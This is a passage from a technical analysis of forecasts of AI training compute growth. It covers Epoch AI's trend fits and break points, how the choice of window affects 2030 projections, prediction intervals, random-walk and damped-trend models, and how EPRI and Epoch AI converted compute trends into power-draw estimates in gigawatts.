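These odds are probably too generous. The BIC calculation treats every model as a separate piece of evidence, but a handful of companies built most of the top 10, often with the same chips, and outsiders estimated their compute by the same methods. Epoch AI also tested only a straight line, a kink, a jump and an accelerating curve, not a curve that slows gradually. There is strong evidence that growth at the frontier slowed in the late 2010s, but much weaker evidence that the change happened at one particular moment.

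### Two Go programs and an uncertain date

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, are Google DeepMind programs that learned to play the board game Go. They used far more compute than anything else of their time, mostly to simulate games they could learn from. Epoch AI left them out of its main estimate because it considered them atypical of modern AI.

The effect of these points depends almost entirely on where they fall in the window. In a straight-line fit from 2010 to 2024, they sit near the middle, and the growth factor is 5.3x a year with or without them. In a fit with a kink, they sit right beside the break and pull it upwards. Including them makes the line steeper before 2018 and shallower afterwards, which lowers the recent growth factor from 4.2x to 3.3x a year.

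Epoch AI's main text describes the 3.3x version as the best fit once the two AlphaGo programs are included, but in its table the version with a jump has a better BIC, lower by about 6 points. The jump lets the later line start below those programs, which raises recent growth to 4.4x a year. The 3.3x estimate is therefore weaker than it first appears, because it depends on both including the outliers and requiring the two lines to meet.

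Outliers are even more misleading when you look only at record holders. By the estimates available in 2021, GPT-3 used just 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out almost three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues recount that one analyst concluded from such figures that growth had stalled. Growth looked very slow because the comparison started from AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's 2018 estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time came from a window that ended soon after AlphaGo Zero appeared, which made growth look very fast.

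Epoch AI warns that neither the date of the slowdown nor the growth rates are robust. For the top 10 without AlphaGo, the best-fitting break is January 2018, but the interval runs from October 2016 to August 2019 (Epoch AI labels it 80% in the text and 90% in the table). For the top language models, the interval runs from April 2019 to December 2021. The cause of the frontier slowdown is also uncertain. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that researchers in the early 2010s were using far less compute than they could have, so training compute grew quickly as they caught up with the hardware they already had. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large, purpose-built clusters, which take longer to assemble. If that is right, the early growth cannot return, and forecasters have a good reason to exclude that period from their extrapolations.

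Break-point tests are least useful for detecting recent changes, which are the ones forecasters most need to know about. Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of a break, so its test could not detect a break among the ten newest models. In a top 10 series, those ten models cover roughly the last year of releases.

It is also hard to confirm that a kink improves predictions. Epoch AI removed a tenth of the models at a time, fitted a line to the rest and measured how far it missed the removed ones. For the top 10 without AlphaGo, the kink reduced the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51. The bent and straight lines stay close together inside the window and separate after the last data point, so a test on models from inside the window gives little evidence about which will forecast better.

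### What the dates do to a forecast for 2030

From Grok 4, released in July 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to the start of 2030 is four and a half years. The forecast is therefore

C(2030) = 5 × 10²⁶ × g^4.5

The table below shows the result for four of the growth factors, along with the same calculation starting from GPT-6 Astra, at about 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026.

| Growth factor | Source of the rate | FLOP in 2030, from Grok 4 | FLOP in 2030, from GPT-6 Astra |
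|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x | Top 10 after 2018, with AlphaGo and a kink | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 4.2x | Top 10 after 2018, without AlphaGo | 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 5.3x | Top 10 since 2010 | 9 × 10²⁹ | 2.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 9.5x | Notable language models since 2017 | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 1.8 × 10³⁰ |

When the lines are extended from Grok 4, the highest forecast for 2030 is more than a hundred times the lowest. Most of that range comes from the 9.5x line, which a careful forecaster would reject because it includes the catch-up. The forecasts from the three lines for the top 10 still differ by a factor of eight. Including or excluding two Go programs from 2017 changes the 2030 forecast by a factor of three.

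Starting from Astra lowers every forecast. Astra used about twice as much compute as Grok 4 and came out 14 months later, while even the slowest rate in the table implies a fourfold increase over that time. The shortfall may reflect slower growth or an error in the estimates. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 figure largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as often vague. A forecast that starts from a single model carries any error in that model's compute estimate through to 2030.

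### The case for 4x to 5x

Epoch AI defends its headline range on the grounds that different ways of looking at the data give similar answers, which suggests that the range isn't just the product of one odd definition. The rates for notable models, for the top 10 after 2018, for the top language models after mid-2020 and for Google DeepMind's largest models (4.9x a year) all fall within it. OpenAI's rate is slightly above the range, and Meta's is higher still, at 7.1x, but with a wide margin of error.

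This is weaker evidence than it would be if the series were independent, because they share models. GPT-4 appears in four of them, as a notable model, a top 10 model, a top 10 language model and one of OpenAI's largest models. Gemini Ultra also appears in four, with Google DeepMind's series in place of OpenAI's. The two top 10 lists are very similar for recent years because the largest models since about 2020 have mostly been language models. An error in one shared estimate would affect several slopes at once, as it would with top-N lists of different lengths.

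The growth rates for notable models and the top 10 also moved into the same range, one rising and the other falling. Up to June 2020, training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the top 10. Adding four more years of data changed the rates to 4.1x and 5.3x, and starting the top 10 series in 2018 lowered its rate to 4.2x. But the 4.1x rate is an average over fourteen years, while the 4.2x rate covers only the period after a break that Epoch AI located using the same data. For notable models since February 2022, growth was 4.4x a year, but the interval of 1.5x to 11.8x is too wide to confirm anything.

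The defence is partly right, because every fit for the top 10 that allows a break gives recent growth between 3.3x and 6.7x a year, with either type of break and with or without AlphaGo. So growth at the frontier was clearly fast in the years up to 2024, and 4x to 5x a year is a reasonable central estimate. But that range is too narrow to show how much the choice of window matters. Over four years, growth of 3.3x a year gives a 119-fold increase, while 6.7x gives about a 2,000-fold one.

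Readers should also check the dates before comparing headline growth rates. In 2024, Epoch AI summarised recent frontier growth as 4x a year, based on the top 10 models of all kinds after 2018. By November 2026, it gave 5x a year, based on the top 5 language models since 2020. The higher figure does not by itself show that growth accelerated, because the series, the start date and the end date had all changed. A window starting in 2020 may also include the end of the language models' catch-up, because the date of that break is uncertain.

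### A procedure for setting the window

Before calculating any slopes, forecasters should write down a rule for choosing the window, based on something other than the slope. For language models, the window could start with the first one to use more training compute than any earlier AI model. For the top 10, it could start when developers began to need purpose-built clusters. A round number such as 2020 is acceptable if the forecaster says they chose it only for convenience.

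The end date needs a rule too, because the newest estimates are often the least reliable. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but marks the figure "speculative". One option is to end the window at the last quarter in which most estimates are graded better than "speculative". This makes the line somewhat out of date. Waiting may not bring better figures either, since companies keep them secret for competitive reasons, as Anthropic's McCandlish acknowledged in a report by IT之家.

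After fixing a rule for choosing the dates, the forecaster should run the same fit for every other reasonable pair of start and end dates and publish all the slopes in a grid, with start years down the side and end years across the top. Every fit must use the same data series, and if it contains outliers, the forecaster should publish two grids, one with them and one without. The slope from the stated rule remains the main result, and the other slopes show how much it depends on the dates.

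A grid of start and end dates can also show a drift in the growth rate that a single slope hides. For example, the growth factor for the top 10 since 2010 fell when the end date moved from June 2020 to May 2024. If the slope keeps falling as the end date moves forward, the forecaster should report the decline next to the headline rate, because a line that extends the average slope of the whole window will probably be too steep.

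## Fitting the line and stating the error

Once a forecaster has chosen the models and dates, fitting the line is easy, but estimating its error takes more work. Epoch AI estimates that compute grew 4.2x a year for the ten largest runs since 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. Over five years, that compounds to growth of about 1,300-fold, with a range of 600-fold to 2,800-fold. This range covers only the error in the slope, and a forecast for 2029 can go wrong in several other ways.

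### The fit and the slope interval

The least-squares fit uses the logarithms of compute. If it used the raw values, the last few runs would almost entirely determine the line, because they are thousands of times larger than the early ones.

If the scatter around the line is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, converting the line back into FLOP gives a forecast of the median model's training compute. The average would be higher, because a run at ten times the median raises the average much more than a run at a tenth of the median lowers it.

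The standard error of the slope is

SE = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where s is the typical distance of the points from the line, in orders of magnitude. A 90% slope interval is then

b ± 1.645 × SE.

For growth of 4.2x a year, b is 0.623 orders of magnitude a year. The interval of 3.6x to 4.9x corresponds to 0.556 to 0.690, or 0.067 either side of b, so SE is about 0.041. Over five years the 0.067 becomes 0.335, a factor of 2.2. Dividing and multiplying 1,300 by 2.2 gives the range of 600 to 2,800.

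Slopes fitted over short windows have much larger standard errors. If models appear at a steady rate, halving the window halves both the number of models and the spread of their dates, so the standard error nearly triples. For notable models from February 2022 to May 2024, the interval for growth is 1.5x to 11.8x a year, which compounds to between 8-fold and about 230,000-fold over five years.

Epoch AI calculated its intervals with a bootstrap instead of the formula. The computer draws n models at random from a list of n, putting each one back before the next draw, so some models appear two or three times and others not at all. It fits a line to this resample and records the slope. After 1,000 rounds, it sorts the slopes and takes the range of the middle 90% as the interval.

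The bootstrap does not require the scatter to follow a bell curve, and it also works for a line with a kink. The break point can differ between resamples, so the interval of 3.6x to 4.9x includes some uncertainty about when growth slowed. The bootstrap can also reveal a fragile fit. When Epoch AI allowed a kink in the series of all notable models, the central estimate of recent growth was 5.6x a year, but the upper end of the interval was 107,494x. In some resamples, the break presumably fell in late 2023, leaving only a handful of models to fit the later slope.

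Epoch AI's conflicting labels of 80% and 90% affect its slope intervals as well as its break dates. If 3.6x to 4.9x a year is an 80% interval, the 90% interval is about 3.5x to 5.1x, and the range for total growth over five years widens to roughly 490x to 3,500x.

### From the slope to a future run

A slope interval is a type of confidence interval, a range for a fixed but unknown quantity. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, keeps that term separate from a prediction interval, which is a range for a value that does not exist yet. For a straight line, the 90% prediction interval at a future date t* is

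ŷ ± 1.645 × √(s² + s²/n + (t* − t̄)² × SE²)

where ŷ is the height of the line at that date. The first term under the root is the scatter of individual models around the line. The second is the error in the line's height at the mean date, and the third is the error in its slope, which grows with distance from the mean date.

The kinked line's average squared error on top 10 models left out of the fit is 0.51, which gives a rough value for the scatter. Epoch AI does not state the unit, but only squared orders of magnitude are consistent with the width of its slope intervals. The square root is 0.71 orders of magnitude, so a typical top 10 model lies about a factor of five above or below the line.

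A forecast for May 2029 is five years past the end of the data. If the models since 2018 are evenly spaced in time, their mean date is in early 2021, about 8.2 years before the forecast date. The slope term is then (8.2 × 0.041)² = 0.11, and with several dozen models the middle term is small enough to ignore. The square root of 0.51 + 0.11 is 0.79, and multiplying by 1.645 gives 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. One of the top 10 runs in May 2029 could therefore use from 66 to 26,000 times as much compute as the line's value for May 2024.

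This calculation is approximate, partly because it applies the scatter since 2010 to the years after 2018. It also covers any run in the top 10. Someone who only needs to forecast the largest run, for example to plan a power connection, should use the scatter of record-holding runs around the trend for those runs, which may well be smaller.

Adding data narrows the interval for the slope but doesn't reduce the scatter of models around the line. Epoch AI's fit to 333 compute estimates, covering all notable models since 2010, gives a slope interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Yet the average squared error is 3.27, so about one notable model in ten falls more than a thousandfold above or below the line.

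Even the prediction interval assumes that growth continues at the same rate. Suppose compute grows 4.2x a year for two years and 3x a year for the next three. It would then grow about 480-fold over the five years, which is below the bottom of the slope interval. If growth instead slows after two years to a doubling every 20 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law (the long-running trend in computer chips), the five-year increase is about 60-fold.

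Statisticians have known for decades that this tends to make prediction intervals too narrow. In *Prediction intervals too narrow*, Rob Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty: random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the past data will continue. Most prediction intervals include only the random error. When Hyndman and colleagues tested nominal 95% intervals from a common family of forecasting models on held-back data, the intervals contained only 71% to 87% of the outcomes.

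A slope interval covers only the error in the parameter estimates and leaves out even the random error. Chatfield considers parameter error usually less important than uncertainty about the model itself, though it can matter in samples smaller than about 50. So the slope interval, which is the one most often reported with a compute trend, probably measures one of the smaller errors.

### Why successive runs are not independent

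Like the BIC, both the formula and the ordinary bootstrap treat the models as independent, but training runs are not. A run enters a running top 10 only if it is larger than the tenth-largest run so far, so one very large run raises the threshold for later runs. The dependence is stronger among record holders, because each record has to exceed the last.

Runs also share developers, chips and estimation methods, and a delay in a new generation of chips can hold back every developer at once. A bootstrap cannot detect an error shared by many of the compute estimates, because it draws every resample from the same list of estimates. For example, if all the recent estimates are too high, all 1,000 slopes will be too steep.

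As a result, several models in a row tend to lie on the same side of the line. A common approximation for the number of independent points is

n_eff = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the distances of neighbouring models from the line. If ρ is 0.5, a hundred models carry as much information as 33, and the slope interval should be √3, or 1.7, times as wide. The interval of 3.6x to 4.9x becomes 3.2x to 5.5x, and the five-year range goes from 600 to 2,800 to about 340 to 5,000.

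The 0.5 is only an example, but forecasters can measure the correlation in their own data. A standard check is the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is near 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and falls towards 0 when they move together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied it to fitted lines relating cost to cumulative production for 51 products and technologies. In about half the cases the statistic was lower than R², the share of the variation that the line explains. This is a warning sign that two series may appear related only because both drift over time.

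Resampling in blocks is a partial remedy, for example by drawing whole companies or whole years instead of single models. This keeps related runs together and usually gives a wider interval, but it cannot correct an error that affects every block.

### A random walk instead of a line

The other option is to change the model. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replaced the straight line with a random walk with drift:

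yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the quantity in year t, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock.

The straight-line and random-walk models give different forecasts after a surprise. Suppose a company trains a run three times as large as the trend predicted. The straight line predicts that the next run will return to the trend, while the random walk predicts growth from the new level, which makes every later forecast three times as high. The random walk is often more realistic for training compute, because a cluster is still there the year after a company builds it. But if outsiders simply overestimated the run's size, their error has no bearing on the next run, and the straight line gives a better forecast.

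A random-walk forecast starts from the latest value and adds the estimated drift for each year ahead. The estimated drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them, because the intermediate values cancel out. This makes the method even more sensitive to the end points than least squares, where GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra had 87% of the weight in the five-model line.

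The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the drift, which has a variance of K²/m before the forecaster multiplies it by τ years. For a five-year forecast from five yearly changes, the bracket equals 10. With fifteen yearly changes it equals 6.7, so three times as much history reduces the typical error by only 18%. The future shocks would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

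For GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, which span 6.3 years, the method gives a drift of 3.65x a year, or about 650-fold over five years. K, adjusted for the unequal gaps between releases, is about 0.21 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.6. The standard error after five years is 0.21 × √(5 + 25/6.3) = 0.63 orders of magnitude. Because K is estimated from only four changes, the multiplier for a 90% interval rises from 1.645 to 2.35. The interval therefore runs from roughly 20-fold to 20,000-fold, a factor of 30 either side of the 650-fold forecast.

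About three quarters of the estimated variance comes from one step, the small increase from Grok 4 to Astra. The figures for Grok 4 and Astra are also among the least certain, so K could easily be wrong.

### How these intervals did on other technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. For every possible starting date in the past, they estimated the drift from the previous six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

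The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by autocorrelation, the tendency of an unusually good year to follow another. They added part of each year's shock to the next year's change:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon. The expected squared error at long horizons is about 1.9 times that of the simple random walk, so the interval is 1.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. If training compute had the same autocorrelation, the range from the five runs would widen to between about 6-fold and 74,000-fold. Five runs are too few for this method to give a useful forecast.

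This is the best evidence that past data can give a realistic error margin for a trend, but it has weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors. When they averaged the values estimated from individual technologies, they got 0.25, which their tests rejected. They also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because these had shown no significant improvement over the full period, which a forecaster could not have known in advance.

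Farmer and Lafond also tested costs, whereas training compute is a quantity that companies choose to produce. In an appendix on solar energy, they warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. They point out that a 1980 forecast of nuclear power based on production data would have been far too optimistic.

Technologies that improved faster also improved less regularly. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K rises by about 0.76 for each unit of μ, in natural logarithms. If that relation held for a quantity growing 5x a year, a typical yearly shock would be a factor of about 3.5, much larger than the 1.6 from the five runs. The 3.5 is unreliable because growth of 5x a year is well outside the range of their data, but it suggests that a fast trend needs a wide margin of error.

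An earlier study, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), used ordinary straight-line fits to forecast the costs of 62 technologies, testing six formulas for how costs fall. Exponential decline over time did almost as well as the best formula, which related cost to cumulative production. A more flexible formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast badly. Adding kinks to a compute trend also makes the fit more flexible, so this result is a reason for caution about doing so.

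Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew steadily with the forecast horizon, so the error grew at an accelerating rate. Their forecast for household solar electricity, from data up to 2009, had an expected error of a factor of 2 for 2020 and more than 5 for 2030. Errors were also correlated over time, so they had to allow for this in their statistical model. Their results offer compute forecasters some support, because production of most of the technologies grew roughly exponentially, though the fit ranged from very good to rather poor.

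Later tests are also fairly encouraging. Lafond and colleagues repeated the Farmer and Lafond exercise with cumulative production in place of time, and the errors were again consistent with their model. But they gave the model the true future production figures, which is like telling a compute forecaster in advance how much companies will spend. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors in processors from 1970 to 2014. Their bootstrap prediction intervals contained all the observations from 2014 to 2018. This was an easy test because it covered only four years of one unusually steady trend, and the intervals may have contained every observation because they were too wide.

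The same review covers a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which costs fell faster than every method predicted. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* attributes the comparison to Meng and colleagues and reports that data-based models still did better than expert judgement. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite bias at horizons beyond about 11 years, where progress was slightly slower than predicted. Trend forecasts can therefore overestimate or underestimate progress, and using several methods does not help if they all err in the same direction.

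### Letting growth fade

A straight line also has a single central forecast in which growth never slows. A damped trend multiplies the yearly growth, on the logarithmic scale, by a damping factor φ between 0 and 1. The growth over h years is then

b × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

orders of magnitude. With φ = 1 this is the ordinary straight line. The table starts from 4.2x a year and applies different amounts of damping.

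| Damping factor φ | Growth factor in year 5 | Increase over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 4.2x | 1,300-fold |
| 0.95 | 3.0x | 480-fold |
| 0.9 | 2.3x | 200-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.6x | 47-fold |

If the logarithmic growth rate fell by 5% each year, the slowdown would be hard to notice at first, but the five-year forecast would be lower than the one calculated from the bottom of the slope interval.

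Damped trends have generally done better than straight ones in forecasting competitions, in which researchers run many methods on the same data. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) tested damping on 1,001 business, economic and population series from one of these competitions. Methods with a straight trend had typically overshot at long horizons. Allowing damping cut the average error 18 steps ahead from 24.8% to 21.7%, with no loss of accuracy at short horizons.

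The benefit of damping depended on the type of data. In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The method damped only about 20% of them, and its accuracy was about the same as a straight line's. On strong trends, a rival system that damped every series produced forecasts far below the actual values at long horizons. Training compute is closer to these strong yearly trends than to the erratic monthly series where damping helped most.

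Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, looked at 3,003 series from a later competition, M3. Damping fit best in 84% of them with one method of setting the starting values and in 70% with another. For yearly series alone, the shares were 71% and 57%. With the second method, the single model chosen most often for yearly series was the undamped random walk with drift, which Farmer and Lafond used.

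The competitions show that trends often fade, which is a good reason to extend the lower end of the range for compute, but they don't show that forecasters should lower their central estimate. A forecaster can't reliably estimate φ from a few years of frontier runs, because values of 0.95 and 1 look almost the same over that time.

An early projection by Epoch AI, starting from 2022, used a similar idea. It assumed that compute would initially double every six months and that growth would then slow towards the pace of Moore's law. Because the timing of the slowdown was uncertain, Epoch AI considered three scenarios in which the fast trend lasted about 8, 12 or 18 more years, weighted at 75%, 20% and 5%. It then simulated 10,000 paths, resampling the past data and drawing a new date for the slowdown each time.

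Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 was 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range of 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹. The lower end is about 90 times below the median, while the upper end is only about six times above it. A range should be lopsided in this way when the main risk is a slowdown. But Epoch AI included no scenario in which growth sped up, and the top of its range for 2025 was 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It later estimated that Grok 4 used more than three times as much.

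### Caveats in the text, narrow bands on the chart

Epoch AI is open about these problems. The 2022 post states near the top that "we present projections, not predictions", and the 2024 analysis warns that "the trend is sensitive to many choices".

Neither of these warnings changes the width of the interval, so a reader who copies 3.6x to 4.9x from a chart into a planning document has no number for the errors the text describes. The five-year ranges below all come from reasonable treatments of the data.

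| Range | Errors it covers | Increase over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's recommended 4x to 5x | Some differences between series | 1,000 to 3,100 |
| Slope interval, top 10 since 2018 | Slope, with independent models | 600 to 2,800 |
| The same with a correlation of 0.5 | Slope, with related models | 340 to 5,000 |
| Prediction interval, one top 10 run | Slope and scatter | 66 to 26,000 |
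| Random walk, five large runs | Drift and accumulating shocks | 20 to 20,000 |
| Slope interval, notable models 2022 to 2024 | Slope in a short window | 8 to 230,000 |

The rows describe different quantities, so the right range to report depends on the question and is not always the widest. A slope interval is correct for describing how fast compute grew in the past. It is misleading when drawn as a band around a future run, because readers will expect about nine in ten future runs to fall inside it. Whoever draws the chart is best placed to prevent that misreading, and a caveat several paragraphs away is not enough.

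### What an adequate error statement contains

Forecasters should first name the quantity they are predicting, because the height of the trend line, a typical top 10 run and the largest run all need different intervals. They should then give a prediction interval for a specific date, with its percentage, and explain how they allowed for correlated runs and shared errors in the compute estimates. If the chart has a band covering several years, they should also state that the percentage applies to each date separately. As Chatfield notes, the chance of at least one miss over the whole period is higher than the chance of a miss on any single date.

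The choice of window needs its own range, because the interval from a single fit does not include that uncertainty. A possible change in the trend also needs its own range. The data cannot give a reliable probability of such a change, so the forecaster has to judge how likely it is and state that as a number. Anyone who then simulates power draw, as EPRI and Epoch AI did, will carry all of these errors into the result.

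For the ten largest runs, with data up to May 2024, a statement might look like this:

If growth stays at 4.2x a year, the trend line will rise about 1,300-fold by May 2029, and a given top 10 run has a 90% chance of falling between 66 and 26,000 times the line's 2024 value. This interval is probably too narrow because it assumes the runs are independent and leaves out shared errors in the estimates. Other reasonable fits give a rise in the line of 390-fold to 13,500-fold. The forecaster sees a one in three chance that growth will slow to 3x a year or less by mid-2026, which would limit the rise to about 480-fold.

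The one-in-three figure is invented for this example. A real forecaster would have to support such a figure with evidence about money, chips and electricity, which the fitted line does not include.

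## Converting compute growth into power draw

Utilities need forecasts in megawatts. To convert a trend in training compute into a trend in power, a forecaster also needs to know how fast chips are becoming more efficient and how fast training runs are getting longer. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI combined all three trends and projected that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW.

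### From operations to megawatts

Training compute is the product of a cluster's power draw, its energy efficiency and the length of the run:

C = P × E × T

where P is in watts, E is the number of FLOP the cluster gets from each joule of energy, and T is in seconds. The power draw is therefore C/(E × T), and the growth factors follow the same rule:

power growth = compute growth / (efficiency growth × run length growth)

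xAI's Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on a cluster that drew 150 MW for around 120 days. At full power the cluster would have used 1.6 × 10¹⁵ joules, which works out at 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. The same calculation for GPT-4, with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 22 MW and 95 days, gives 1.1 × 10¹¹. Efficiency therefore rose 2.3-fold between the two, and the run was 1.26 times as long, which accounts for the gap between the 20-fold rise in compute and the sevenfold rise in power.

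EPRI gives a worked example with annual rates. If compute grows 4x a year, runs lengthen by 26% and hardware becomes 40% more efficient, then power grows

4 / (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27x a year.

This is close to the 2.1x and 2.2x a year that EPRI and Epoch AI measured directly for the top 10 and the top 5. The match is partly luck, because the inputs describe different groups of models. The 4x growth in compute is for frontier runs, while the 26% growth in run length is for notable models of every size since 2010. Among the top 10 since 2018, run length grew about 50% a year, which lowers the formula's result to 1.9x. Over five years, the formula's original result produces 2.4 times as much power as 1.9x does.

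### What the efficiency figure includes

Chips account for only part of a cluster's efficiency. An Nvidia H100 is rated at 700 W, but EPRI estimates that each one needs about 1,500 W including servers, networking and cooling. Utilisation in large runs is also only 30% to 40%.

The forecast holds overhead and utilisation constant and counts only gains from better chips and simpler number formats. This is reasonable, since there is limited room for improvement elsewhere. Google's data centres use only about 10% more electricity than the computers inside them, so perfect cooling would save about 9%. Removing all server overhead would save at most half the power, equal to two or three years of progress in chips.

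Energy efficiency rose 26% a year in a set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, and 40% a year in a set of nine widely used AI chips. The larger set gives a more precise estimate, but the smaller one is closer to what frontier developers buy. EPRI and Epoch AI used the average, 33%, as their low case. Their high case, 52%, assumes that developers also switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers over five years and that this doubles efficiency. They acknowledge that efficiency may not fully double, because less precise numbers can make training work less well.

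Using 52% instead of 33% nearly halves the power forecast after five years. Neither rate would reach a physical limit in that time. One estimate puts the limit for current types of processor at 50 to 1,000 times today's efficiency, which would take at least a decade to reach.

### The August 2025 forecast

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast power growth by extending the historical growth of the top 5 and, separately, by running a simulation that drew a random growth rate for each of the three factors. The simulation's ranges were 3.6x to 4.9x a year for compute, 33% to 52% for efficiency and 10% to 20% for run length. The median result was power growth of 2.6x a year, with 2.2x at the 10th percentile and 2.9x at the 90th.

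The published result can be reproduced without a simulation. Dividing compute growth of 4.2x by the midpoints of the other two ranges gives 2.6x. If all three ranges are 90% intervals, adding their variances on a logarithmic scale gives a range of 2.2x to 2.9x. About 80% of the variance comes from compute, so the power forecast is mostly the interval for the compute trend's slope converted into power, and it has the same omissions.

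The simulation gives faster power growth than the historical record mainly because EPRI and Epoch AI expected training runs to lengthen more slowly than in the past. The historical rate is therefore at the bottom of their range. If compute growth slowed to 3x a year, with the other factors at their midpoints, power would grow only 1.8x a year, and the largest run in 2030 would draw 1.7 GW, well below the forecast range.

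A separate estimate comes from the machines used for training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, estimated to cover 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The power capacity of the leading systems in the dataset grew 1.95x a year. This method does not require estimating the length of each training run, but some of the machines were used mainly for scientific research.

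The table applies each growth rate for five years from the start of 2025, with two different starting points.

| Source of the rate | Growth factor | 2030, starting from 80 MW | 2030, starting from 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading supercomputers | 1.95x | 2.3 GW | 4.2 GW |
| Top 10 training runs | 2.1x | 3.3 GW | 6.1 GW |
| Top 5 training runs, and simulation's 10th percentile | 2.2x | 4.1 GW | 7.7 GW |
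| Simulation's median | 2.6x | 9.5 GW | 18 GW |
| Simulation's 90th percentile | 2.9x | 16 GW | 31 GW |

The forecast of 4 to 16 GW is consistent with a baseline of 80 MW. EPRI's text mentions a baseline of around 100 MW, which would give 5 to 21 GW.

### Where the line starts

A line fitted to the top 5 training runs understates the largest of them, so EPRI and Epoch AI raised the line by 0.84 standard deviations of the scatter around it. In a normal distribution, 0.84 standard deviations above the mean is the 80th percentile.

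The choice of the 80th percentile, which is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, is debatable. The largest of five runs drawn independently from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If one standard deviation is a factor of two, using 0.84 raises the line by a factor of 1.8, and using 1.16 raises it by a factor of 2.2.

Even after the adjustment, the line was at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, when Grok 3's cluster drew 150 MW. At 2.2x a year, the line takes almost ten months to reach 150 MW. EPRI discloses this gap in an appendix. One run above the line doesn't show that the line is wrong, but there is a good case for starting from 150 MW, as a random-walk forecast would, which nearly doubles every forecast for 2030.

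Raising the whole line by a fixed factor also assumes that the largest system's power capacity grows as fast as that of the leading systems as a group. Among supercomputers, it grew more slowly. The system with the most power capacity in January 2019 was Summit, a US government machine at 13 MW, according to Epoch AI, and by 2025 it was xAI's Colossus at 280 MW. The maximum therefore grew 1.6x to 1.7x a year, compared with 1.95x for the leading systems as a group.

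Forecasts with different growth rates can also appear to agree because they start from different points. Epoch AI projected that the leading supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 GW, which is close to the simulation's median for the largest run. Doubling Colossus's 280 MW every year for five years gives that 9 GW. The supercomputer forecast grows more slowly than the simulation but starts from more than three times as much power.

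### Why the three factors are not independent

The simulation draws each growth rate separately, so a low rate for run length has no effect on the rate for compute. In practice, developers choose both. Suppose that runs stop getting longer altogether, while efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year. A developer can respond in either of two ways:

| Response | Compute growth | Power growth | Compute after five years | Power after five years |
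|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed: runs keep lengthening by 26% | 4x | 2.27x | 1,024-fold | 60-fold |
| Build clusters faster to keep compute on trend | 4x | 2.86x | 1,024-fold | 190-fold |
| Build clusters at the old pace | 3.17x | 2.27x | 323-fold | 60-fold |

After five years, the limit on run length either triples the power needed or cuts compute to a third, and a forecaster cannot use the identity to determine which will happen. The simulation covers only the first case, in which faster building supplies the extra power.

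EPRI cautions in a box beside the model that "these factors are not necessarily independent". It says that if run length grows more slowly, companies may build faster or "may instead accept a slower growth rate in total compute". Epoch AI repeats the warning in its summary. Efficiency presents a similar problem, because a developer short of electricity might use more efficient chips to train a larger model with the same power. Efficiency gains would then raise compute growth without changing power growth.

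EPRI and Epoch AI still had some reason to treat compute growth as fixed, because the trend had been stable and developers need time to prepare data and run experiments before they can train a larger model. They offered the historical trend in power as a more conservative forecast, since it doesn't require the three factors to vary separately. They did not model how much electricity would be available to AI companies, and wrote that it was unclear whether 10 GW runs would be feasible by 2030.

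The historical trend is a better central estimate than the simulation's median because it reflects how developers have traded off the three factors. The simulation is more useful as a high case, in which developers are determined to keep compute on trend after training runs stop getting longer.

### How long a run can last

Developers have good reasons not to let a run go on indefinitely. Suppose a model has a fixed release date and its developer starts training T years earlier. A longer run can perform more operations, but it also starts with older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of eʳ a year, the useful compute is proportional to

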